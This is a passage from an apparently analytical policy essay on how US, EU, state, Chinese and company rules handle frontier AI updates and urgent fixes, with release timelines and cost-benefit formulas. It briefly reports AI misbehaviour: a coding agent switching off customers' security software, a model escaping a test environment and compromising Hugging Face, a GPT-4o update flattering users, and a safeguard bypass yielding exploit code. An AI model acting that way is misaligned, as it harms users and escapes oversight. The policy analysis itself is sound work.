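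This is lighter than notify-and-release in one way, because the developer can publish the report on the day of release and nobody has to check it afterwards. Writing the report is the only step that could delay the security fix.

The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. One lab could set the threshold at a five-point rise on a set of tests, and another could rely on the judgment of its safety staff. Under either approach, a two-point gain would probably not count. But a lab that retrained the model because of a dangerous behavior might reasonably call the modification substantial for that reason alone.

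The flaw may have to be reported even if the fix does not. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape control. A model switching off a customer's security software wouldn't qualify on its own, but it might if people were hurt or the model had hidden what it was doing from the developer.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. She and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. New York gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a lab to get permission before releasing an update.

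Federal law could change which updates go to review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* instead proposes a national framework that builds on the state laws, which could apply their undefined trigger for review nationwide.

### China's registration system

China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The assessment includes checks on training data and on how the model answers sensitive questions, many of them political. The US government, by contrast, is concerned about models' hacking skills.

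The rules for registering algorithms give officials 30 working days to decide once a company's paperwork is complete. Registering a generative AI service is a separate process, and companies have described it taking several months. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed the first time for unclear reasons, passed the second time, and needed months to complete the process. There are no official statistics on waiting times, so it is hard to say whether waits of several months are typical or whether reviews have become faster.

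Updates face easier requirements. Under the national technical standard for these services, providers are to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the standard doesn't precisely define "important". A company must also correct its algorithm registration within 10 working days of a change to its registered details. Both steps come after the update, so they don't delay it.

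Chinese companies' behavior fits this reading. DeepSeek moved its public chatbot to a new version at least four times in 2025, sometimes only a month or two apart. It could hardly have kept up that pace if each version had needed a new review lasting several months. Officials may have approved some updates quickly and informally, out of public view.

A Chinese lab with a registered service would probably have to repeat its own tests on the retrained coding model if it considered the update important. An American lab that doesn't offer the model to the Chinese public wouldn't have to do anything.

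### When companies repeat their own tests

Many developers also have safety policies that commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in 2025. These policies are easier to apply to updates than most of the laws because some of them use numbers, but a company can rewrite its own policy at any time.

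Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, had two triggers for a comprehensive assessment. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

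Two weeks of retraining for a small gain would fall far short of a fourfold increase. The time trigger is less predictable because it depends on when the lab last assessed the model. The retraining would need no comprehensive assessment if the last one was a month earlier, but it would push the total past six months if the last one was 25 weeks earlier. A lab could be tempted to release a doubtful update just before the deadline, much as FDA approvals bunched before the agency's deadlines.

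Anthropic moved away from these triggers in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy, which relies more on risk reports every three to six months. Periodic reports don't delay individual fixes, but an update can be in use for months before it appears in one, unless the company considers the new model significantly more capable and discusses it earlier.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers an incremental update if it increases capability by an unexpectedly large amount. It also covers a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier safety reports would no longer apply. OpenAI would presumably run a few quick tests on the retrained model, see a two-point gain, and go ahead.

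All these triggers are better at catching a more capable model than a worse-behaved one. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, caused trouble because it flattered users, not because it had a new capability. Retraining the coding model to leave security software alone could also teach it another bad habit, such as abandoning tasks without telling the user. Labs do test for such habits, but a trigger based on capability would not require them to.

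### The same fix under each rule

The table is for a closed-source model that is large enough for every law to apply and that the lab also offers in China.

| Rule | Does the retrained version count as new? | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Unknown | Possibly up to 30 days of government access, formally voluntary | Unknown |
| EU code | No, but a material change would need a new assessment | Probably only light tests; a full assessment if the change is material | New report within five business days if material; otherwise in the six-month update |
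| California's SB 53 | Only if "substantially modified" by the lab's own criteria | Probably nothing; a published report by release day if substantial | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same trigger as California | Same as California | Nothing |
| China's registration | Depends on whether the update is "important" | Probably nothing | The lab's own assessment if important; corrected registration within 10 working days if details change |
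| Company policies | Probably not | Quick tests; a comprehensive assessment if enough time has passed | Next periodic report, at some companies |

The US framework is the only one that might make a lab wait for an outside reviewer, and the only one whose text is secret. A cautious lab may therefore submit a fix that officials would have let it release without review. Under the other rules, the lab decides, at least at first, whether its own change is big enough to trigger them. This avoids delaying fixes but relies on the judgment of a company that wants to release them.

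### Splitting changes up and saving them up

A vague threshold encourages a lab to split a large change into small ones. Suppose a lab's published criterion for a substantial modification under SB 53 is a five-point gain on a coding test, and it releases three updates that each add two points. If the lab compares each update with the version before it, none counts as a substantial modification, even though the model has gained six points. If it compares each update with the last version it reported on, the third update counts. The FDA's software guidance requires the second method for medical devices, but SB 53 leaves the choice to the developer.

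Anthropic's 2025 triggers avoided this problem by measuring from the last comprehensive assessment. The EU's six-month report also limits what a lab can gain by splitting an update, but the lab could still release several small changes in the meantime without a full assessment of their combined effect. In China, a provider could call each update in a series unimportant, and little in the standard would contradict it.

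Saving up changes makes more sense when each assessment is expensive. Under the EU code, a lab planning three material changes can do one full assessment for all of them instead of three. If one of the changes is a fix that happens to be material, customers may have to wait for it until the other two are ready. A fix that isn't material can be released on its own, so here too the lab has a reason to keep fixes separate from new capabilities.

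If the US framework sends only new models to review, it could encourage a lab to present its next model as an update to the last one. Version numbers would be little help in spotting this, since labs choose their own. If the framework sends every version of a covered model to review, it could encourage larger, less frequent updates. If each review takes the full 30 days and officials accept one version at a time, a lab can release at most about 12 versions a year. A lab that would otherwise update every two weeks would have to put about twice as much into each release.

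A lab in a hurry could also leave the weights alone and add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model never to switch off security software, or a filter that blocks commands that would do so. The executive order and the state laws concern models, and their wording doesn't clearly cover prompts. The EU code is broader. Developers are supposed to consider the software around a model when they assess its risks, and new tools or more computing power per answer can require an updated report. For the security flaw, an instruction that goes out the same evening is better than nothing, but the model may still disobey it, and a lab facing a possible 30-day wait for the retrained version might decide that the instruction is good enough.

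## Frontier AI releases before and after government review began in 2026

OpenAI released new models about as often after the US government began reviewing them in June 2026 as it had over the previous year. That summer, officials kept one of its models from the general public for 13 days and one of Anthropic's for 19 days. Both companies have also chosen to delay releases themselves, sometimes for longer.

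The table lists OpenAI's main releases up to October 2026, because the company numbers most of its models in a single series. It leaves out o3 and o4-mini, which had separate numbers. It dates each model from its first release, even if only a few customers could use it then.

| Model | First release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | 46 |
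| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 115 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26, 2026 | 27 |

The median gap between OpenAI releases was 49 days up to GPT-5.5 and about 46 days from then on, but whether releases slowed depends on which gaps are compared. OpenAI had already sped up before June, with the first three gaps averaging 86 days and the next four about 41. Compared with that faster pace, the waits for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra look like a slowdown. Two short gaps in the fall bring the average back down, but those releases were Sol and Terra, cheaper models that rank below Astra.

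The gaps before June also varied widely. By a rough calculation, the average would have to change by more than 40 days before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a two-week government delay would be too small to detect.

Version numbers don't show whether updates grew. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 in steps of 0.1, then jumped to 6. It also changed what the numbers mean the month review began. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that in the naming system introduced with GPT-5.6, the number gives a model's generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers that can "advance on their own cadence". OpenAI had released several models together before, with GPT-4.1 in three sizes and GPT-5.1 in five versions.

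### Other reasons the pace might have changed

Competition could easily have affected the timing. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the 5th, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 17th, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 19th, according to the *AI Model Tracker*. A company that sees a rival about to launch may rush to release whatever it has ready. Google can't serve as a control for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the June order also applies to its models. Comparing the labs would have the same problem as comparing Apple's and Google's app stores, which differed in much more than review.

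Faster research would shorten the gaps between releases, and a shortage of computing power could lengthen them. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July, many subscribers could use it only for the first week, and for no more than half of their weekly usage. This suggests the model was expensive to run. A lab short of chips may have to choose between serving its current model and training the next one.

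OpenAI also had a security failure that summer when one of its models broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. By September, OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The breach, which was unrelated to government review, could account for much of that lag.

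With so few releases and so many possible causes, the individual cases are more informative than the averages.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it for defense.

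Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that even much weaker ones could do the same. It argued that requiring every developer to recall models over such a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a large financial interest in that argument, and the government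 has not published its own evidence.

To fix the problem, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On June 26, officials let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

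This government-caused delay was a recall rather than review latency in the usual sense, because Anthropic had not been waiting for permission to release. The 19 days also include the time Anthropic needed to train and test the filter. Anthropic doesn't say when the filter was ready, so it is impossible to tell how long the company then waited for approval. The directive may have slowed work on the filter, since it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

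Anthropic considered the reported behavior routine defensive work, so without the order it might have left the filter alone or changed it later. The case is also nearly the opposite of a forgone fix, because government pressure led the company to make a correction it did not think it needed. As a result, programmers had more requests refused. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the bypass was.

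Anthropic promised that when its safeguards are bypassed in future, it will send the new safeguards to the government for independent testing. In the most severe cases, it said it would start deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it had confirmed the problem. If the company keeps to this, it will release urgent filter changes before outsiders test them.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices.

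OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. About 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Altman had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", which sounds like prior approval. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, which is closer to notification.

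McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks. General release began 13 days after the preview started, on July 9 (Android Authority, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options*, 2026).

Government review may not account for all of those 13 days. OpenAI complained about the process, but it also gave its own reasons for a phased release. It was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools, and it wanted to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It might therefore have run a shorter preview anyway. However, OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities before June 26, and the 13 days don't include any time it lost at that stage.

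OpenAI held back all three GPT-5.6 models together, which is the clearest sign of bundling in these cases. Sol was the most capable, and its hacking ability was the most likely reason for concern. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April, and cost half as much, but customers had to wait two weeks for it. OpenAI may have wanted a single launch, but if officials had treated the models separately, it could have released Terra and Luna immediately.

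### Minor versions after June

There is no public sign that OpenAI continued to hold back its smaller releases. On August 7, four weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) listed a new cybersecurity model, gpt-5.6-cyber, and two levels of access for approved defenders.

GPT-6.1 Sol followed on September 29. OpenAI's release notes (2026) describe it as better than GPT-6 Sol at programming and computer use, and nearly as good as Astra for less money. The notes don't mention a government preview. OpenAI released the model first to Pro subscribers and then to other paying customers.

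OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol after Astra's debut on September 3 and replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol within four weeks of that debut. A full 30-day review of GPT-6.1 Sol would have had to begin by August 30, before any GPT-6 model was out. Reviewers could have started that early, but it seems more likely that they finished faster or did not examine this version separately. They may have seen little new risk in it because Astra was already more capable.

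In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra by itself, four weeks after Sol, according to OpenAI's release notes. In June it had released the two tiers together. If review were pushing OpenAI toward bundling, one would expect the opposite change. Anthropic also continued with smaller version steps, releasing Mythos 5.2 in November.

However, these are all new models, and most fixes are much smaller. The release notes show that labs kept releasing minor versions, but they can't show whether labs delayed or abandoned corrections, since a lab can adjust a filter or system prompt without announcing it.

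### Delays the companies chose

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI used the extra time for safety tests and released Astra to selected organizations on September 3, about two weeks after announcing the slowdown. It planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days, but the strongest hacking abilities would stay limited to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

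Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). That is about six times as long as Fable 5 was offline.

On November 30 Amodei announced another delay, of at least six weeks, and news reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay to the training of the next model. The headline of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, suggests a delay to a finished model. The confusion is understandable because Amodei described three separate delays.

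Besides postponing training, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved the filters that detect misuse. Amodei said the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei specified a duration only for the training delay, which the company may extend if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

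The government caused none of this delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its behavior. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. This could slow later releases too, and a researcher who saw only the release dates might blame the government.

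The government may still have influenced the company's choice, though. In Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval, a firm facing a skeptical regulator runs more tests before submitting a drug. A lab that had just seen the government take two models off the market might do the same. Amodei also had political reasons to set an example, since he calls for laws that would slow the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

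In one of those proposals, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Customers could use the model during that time, so the wait would not directly delay a fix, but it could slow the research that leads to later models.

### How a flattering GPT-4o update got out and came back

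OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had to pass only quick internal checks, made the model too flattering. The update had reached all ChatGPT users by a Friday. OpenAI monitored its use over the weekend and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day.

In a follow-up post that May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in automated evaluations and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A small trial would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file, but OpenAI's trial was misleading because people often enjoy flattery.

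The update also combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model flatter users. Large batches are risky because changes can interact in this way. No outside reviewer was involved, so OpenAI must have had reasons other than review delays to combine the changes.

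Afterward OpenAI changed its review process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when a model's metrics were good. It planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for flattery, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

A longer review would have caught the model's flattery only if reviewers had been looking for it, and the American reviewers of 2026 look mainly for hacking skills. If the rollback had also needed a 30-day review, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had the flawed version for about a month instead of a few days. Even a quick rollback can't undo a bad decision that someone made after the model praised it.

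### How long outside testing takes

Outside testers have usually had days or weeks to test frontier models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some tests to a few days, after allowing about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Also in April, the nonprofit evaluator METR said that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model.

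Testing Fable 5 took weeks. Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), several private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Four thousand hours, for example, would be four weeks of full-time work for 25 people. Twice as many testers might finish in half the time if they didn't all find the same weaknesses.

Even so, within three days of the launch the government was acting on a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. The earlier testers may have missed it, or they may have seen similar behavior and thought it harmless. The bypass was narrow, and Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal one, which would unlock many kinds of dangerous help at once. Testing by researchers with different ideas may be more useful than another week of testing by the same team.

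The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards for Fable 5. The new safeguards were created after June 12, and the government lifted its controls on June 30, so testing them took less than 18 days. Testing a filter that targets one known technique may have taken far less time. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

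Better safeguards can slow testing. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal bypass of the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. A tester who has found nothing after several days can't easily tell whether the safeguards are sound or the search was too short.

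Computers can do some of this work. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6's safeguards. That search would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s and about three days on 10,000. A government tester with few chips of its own could therefore need weeks for a search that a lab could finish in days.

Testers can also start earlier. Johnson reported that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They can examine a model during development, so less testing has to wait until the model is finished.

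## Design choices for pre-deployment review of frontier AI

Supporters and critics of government approval for AI models disagree mostly about new models. Both have proposed schemes that would usually let developers fix a known flaw without waiting for permission.

### Positions on approval before release

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) makes a detailed case for approval. He proposes a federal AI agency that would certify models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Developers would need the agency's permission to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and again to release it.

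A model's first version would need approval before release, but the rules for fixes would be looser. A developer that wanted to retrain its model against a newly identified threat would notify the agency, and customers could generally keep using the model in the meantime. The agency would rerun a sample of its tests if the change was significant. Upgrades that make a model more capable would presumably need certification again. In 2024, Salvador assumed a new generation of models every one to two years. Recertification would be a bigger burden for a company that now releases a model about every seven weeks.

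The scheme also requires a developer that retrains its model during the final review to repeat a large share of the tests, while the same retraining a month after release requires only a notice and perhaps a few tests. A developer that finds a moderate flaw in the last week of review might therefore prefer to wait until after release to fix it.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of drug-review deadlines, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Salvador quotes their warning that approval regulation suits settings with "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI doesn't offer yet. They do see one advantage in drug companies having good reason to behave well toward a regulator whose approval they will need for their next product. Salvador thinks AI developers would have the same reason, because rivals overtake each model so quickly.

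AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate, because the FDA has much less leverage once a drug is on the market. But it argues that this approach suits specific applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. It also notes that a drug is "a fixed object", while AI systems change often and need continuous monitoring. This creates a problem for pre-deployment review, because a regulator has the most power before release but much of an AI product's change comes afterward.

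Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, is a prominent critic of licensing. He wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, shortly before joining OpenAI. In it, he accepts that the most capable models could cause catastrophes, but objects that the government had created a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are". Developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball also argues that developers learn to improve their safeguards by watching people use their models.

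Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. Private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, would check whether a lab follows its own safety framework and how it manages its internal use of AI. Labs could then release updates without getting each one approved, which Ball considers essential if models' weights soon change daily or differ between users. He admits that auditors would at first hold labs to standards the labs wrote themselves. According to Ball, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposes a very similar approach.

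Other positions from 2026 fall in between. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which calls the current arrangement arbitrary. OpenAI accepted the staged release of GPT-5.6 but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. In an article from the advocacy group Encode, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests giving officials early access so that they can advise but not veto. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government certification would create a false sense of security and would be harder for startups to afford than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

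A licensing law would also face challenges in US courts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection, though not enough to rule out regulation.

### How AI models differ from drugs and devices

Retraining an AI model can change abilities unrelated to the purpose of the update. By contrast, when Philips changed the foam in its breathing machines, there was no need to check whether the power supply had changed too. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a medical update that silently changes a tenth of a model's legal answers. A test of average accuracy will miss the change if the new answers are right about as often as the old ones. The study found this problem in updates to its two main models and in ten publicly available retrained models.

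A company that hosts its own model can start sending users back to an earlier version within minutes, although OpenAI took about a day to finish rolling back GPT-4o. Surgeons cannot replace a faulty heart lead that quickly. Quick rollback limits the harm from mistakes and so weakens the case for delaying each update, except where the harm outlasts the bad version. For example, rolling back an AI agent does not restore the customer files it deleted.

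Developers cannot recall published weights. They can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it. The case for careful review before the first release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which the US framework currently exempts. Faster review of fixes would help their users less, because the developer can't install the fixes for them.

The industry is also small. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American companies at the frontier, while Salvador counts around 30,000 products under the FDA's medical responsibilities. Reviewers could get to know each AI developer and its models well, but they would learn slowly how often fixes cause new harm. Even if a regulator had seen 60 fixes without any new harm, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

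### Sorting changes by risk

A regulator could require approval for a new model, a notice for a modest retraining, and only a record for a prompt edit. US drug rules already have three such tiers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which covers AI systems that government agencies use to make decisions, argues that a full process for every minor adjustment would "freeze AI deployment". It would reserve extra steps for changes that significantly affect a system's outcomes, its reasoning or the people it affects. For those changes, the agency would publish a notice and explain the expected effect.

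A change in reasoning can be hard to see from outside the model. In one of the paper's examples, retraining shifts a model from relying mainly on people's work history to relying on medical evidence. The paper suggests running the same test cases through both versions and comparing the activity inside the two networks. This can show that something has changed, but a reviewer would still have to work out whether the change matters.

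A review system also needs a rule for which models it covers. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the June order was meant for models with a big jump in hacking ability, not for incremental versions. But version numbers and computing power are both poor guides to the size of a jump. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that was better at programming and mathematics than many frontier models of the time. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10²⁶ calculations that laws usually set as the threshold.

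Measured behavior is a better basis for sorting. The lab would run a fixed set of tests on each new version and compare the results with those of the last version that reviewers fully examined. The programming agent that the lab retrained to stop switching off customers' security software would fall in the middle tier because of its two-point gain in coding, unless earlier small gains had already brought it close to the next tier.

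Labs would do most of this sorting themselves and would be tempted to put doubtful changes in the lowest tier. Random checks would discourage this. If officials examined one in ten of the lowest-tier changes, a lab that misfiled 20 of them would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being caught at least once. Sorting does not guarantee short waits in the top tier, though, as the drug companies surveyed by Deavin and colleagues found.

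### A faster route for fixes

In a fix lane, the lab would identify the flaw, show that the new version corrects it, and use test results to show that little else has changed. Reviewers might have three days to respond. The US Election Assistance Commission has approved at least one small change to a voting system in a day, so short reviews of narrow changes are possible.

The most likely problem with the fast lane for fixes is that labs would use it for other updates. A lab facing a 30-day queue would have a strong incentive to describe its next model as a correction of the last one. The FDA's faster routes for new drugs were meant for unusually promising treatments, but by 2019 about 60% of new drugs used at least one of them, according to the AI Now Institute. The institute found limited evidence that these routes give patients much additional benefit, and some concern that they increase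 risk.

A rule against any gain in capability would prevent this, but it would also exclude the retrained programming agent, because its coding score rose by two points. A small allowance would work better if the lab measures gains from the last fully reviewed version. Otherwise, it could use the allowance again with every fix. The lab would also have to release the fix separately from new features, which removes the temptation to add something to it.

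A separate review lane for fixes can't help much if reviewers have no time for it. It needs its own staff or a rule that fixes go first. That rule would make new models wait longer, and labs may then send more work through the lane. Officials would have to track the share of submissions that use it and tighten the entry test if that share rose.

### When to release an urgent fix before review

Some flaws do so much damage that even three days is too long. Whether to release a fix before review depends on five quantities:

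- h, the harm the flaw does each day
- L, the number of days review takes
- p, the chance that the fix causes a new harm
- d, the chance that review would catch that new harm
- C, the size of the new harm

If the lab waits, users live with the flaw for L days, which costs h·L. A harmful fix may still get through, and the expected cost of that is p·(1 − d)·C. If the lab releases the fix immediately, users avoid the wait, but the expected cost of a new harm rises to p·C. The difference between the two is p·d·C, the harm that review would have prevented. The lab should therefore release first if

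h·L > p·d·C

Suppose a flaw causes one unit of harm each day until it is fixed, and reviewing the fix takes 28 days. The fix has a 5% chance of causing a new harm, and reviewers would catch half of such harms. Waiting for review then causes 28 units of harm. If the new harm would be 400 units, review prevents only 10 expected units, so the fix should be released before review. If it would be 2,000 units, review prevents 50 expected units and should come first. The break-even point is a new harm of 1,120 units.

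| Situation | Cost of waiting (h·L) | Harm that review prevents (p·d·C) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harm of 400 | 28 | 10 | Release first |
| New harm of 2,000 | 28 | 50 | Review first |
| New harm of 2,000, 60-day review | 60 | 50 | Release first |
| New harm of 2,000, reviewers catch only 10% | 28 | 10 | Release first |
| New harm of 400, a stopgap removes 80% of the flaw's harm | 5.6 | 10 | Review first |

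In the third case, review is so slow that skipping it is the better choice even for a risky fix. A one-week review would be better than skipping review or waiting for the slow one, since the loss from waiting would then be only 7. The fourth case shows that waiting gains little when reviewers test for the wrong thing, as tests for hacking would have missed GPT-4o's flattery.

The last case is probably the most useful in practice. A lab can often reduce the harm within hours by returning to an earlier version, switching off a feature or adding a filter. The permanent fix is then less urgent and can go through review. Stopgaps also have drawbacks. For example, Anthropic's new Fable 5 filter refused some harmless requests.

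The lab should set C to an average that includes unlikely disasters. If a fix that goes wrong would usually cause 400 units of harm but has a 1% chance of causing 100,000, the average is 1,396. Review then prevents about 35 units of harm, more than the 28 that waiting causes. A fix to a model's safeguards against biological weapons might carry a small risk of disaster like this, while a fix to its tone almost certainly doesn't.

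The rule changes if the lab can roll back the fix and reviewers examine it while customers are using it. Suppose the new harm is c a day and ends when the review finds it. Releasing first then risks c·L instead of a fixed C, and the length of the review cancels out, leaving

h > p·d·c

With the same 5% and 50%, the lab should release first unless the new harm would be more than 40 times as bad per day as the flaw. This is a strong argument for releasing hosted fixes early, but it applies only to harm that stops when the lab rolls back the update, so it does not cover published weights.

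These numbers are all hard to estimate, and the lab has a stake in the estimates. It usually knows the most about the flaw, but outsiders may suffer most of the damage if the fix goes wrong. Officials could set values of p, d and C in advance for broad types of fix, so that the lab would have to estimate only h during an emergency. Officials could then compare that estimate with what customers reported.

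### Agreeing on changes in advance

A pre-agreed change plan for a frontier model might cover retraining the misuse filter on new attacks, teaching the model to refuse a newly discovered type of dangerous request, or correcting how an agent handles customers' files. Each type of change would have its own tests and limits, and the lab could immediately release any update that passed the tests and stayed within the limits.

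Because retraining can affect unrelated abilities, the plan must cover what should stay the same as well as what should improve. IMDRF's text on device plans already recommends that testing include requirements outside the change that it might still affect. *Where Did the Update Go?* proposes a method for language models. Before training, the developer declares the area where the model's decisions may change. The developer then runs the new version alongside the old one on real requests, without showing users the new answers, and counts every decision that changed outside the declared area.

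For the programming agent, the lab might declare that only decisions about security software will change. It could then run the old and new versions on 1,000 other requests. A drug company can't make this kind of comparison, because it can't give the same patient both versions of a drug at the same moment. If the agent acted differently in 100 of those requests, the update would fail a 1% limit, even if the agent completed as many tasks as before. Nobody has to label the right answers, so a lab could check far more requests than human experts could grade.

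A strict limit on changed decisions would block some harmless updates, because a decision can change without getting worse. Testing on ordinary requests also reveals little about rare attacks. A model could behave identically for a million customers and still have become easier to trick into helping someone build a weapon, so the lab would need separate tests for such attacks.

A plan can also cover only the changes a lab foresees. Most makers of medical AI have not used such plans. Freyer and colleagues want regulators to define what evidence a company needs for changes outside a plan and when those changes require a new assessment. IMDRF's text lets a company propose a plan at the first review or later, when it submits a change to a product already on sale. An AI lab could likewise add a new type of fix to its plan when it submits the first one for ordinary review, so that later fixes of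 that type would not have to wait for review.

### Deadlines and the meaning of silence

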